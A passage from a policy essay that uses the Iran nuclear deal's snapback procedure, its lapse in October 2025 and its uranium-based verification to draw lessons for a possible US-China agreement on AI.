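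The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had an unusual procedure called snapback. Any one participant could restore the United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. The procedure was due to lapse on October 18, 2025, which forced Britain, France and Germany to use it before then or lose the option. They started the process on August 28 and offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored inspections and resumed talks. The two sides did not agree in time, and the sanctions returned in late September. An AI agreement could also make a stricter rule return whenever the parties failed to agree, but the power to invoke it should not expire in the middle of a crisis.

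Delay brought some benefits. For about three and a half years, Iran stayed much further from a bomb than it had been, and inspectors saw more of its programme than before or afterwards. But its engineers kept their knowledge of advanced centrifuges, which neither sanctions nor bombs could remove. This supports Daniel Kokotajlo's point that governments can destroy chips but not knowledge.

Iran was also the only party whose nuclear programme the agreement limited, and it accepted those limits in exchange for relief from sanctions that much stronger countries had imposed. The United States and China would have to restrain each other, and neither could force the other into a one-sided deal without unacceptable harm to itself. Physicists have also known for decades how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, so inspectors in Iran could work backwards from that amount. Nobody has a comparable figure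 for a decisive advantage in AI, so negotiators could not calculate a year's warning in the same way.
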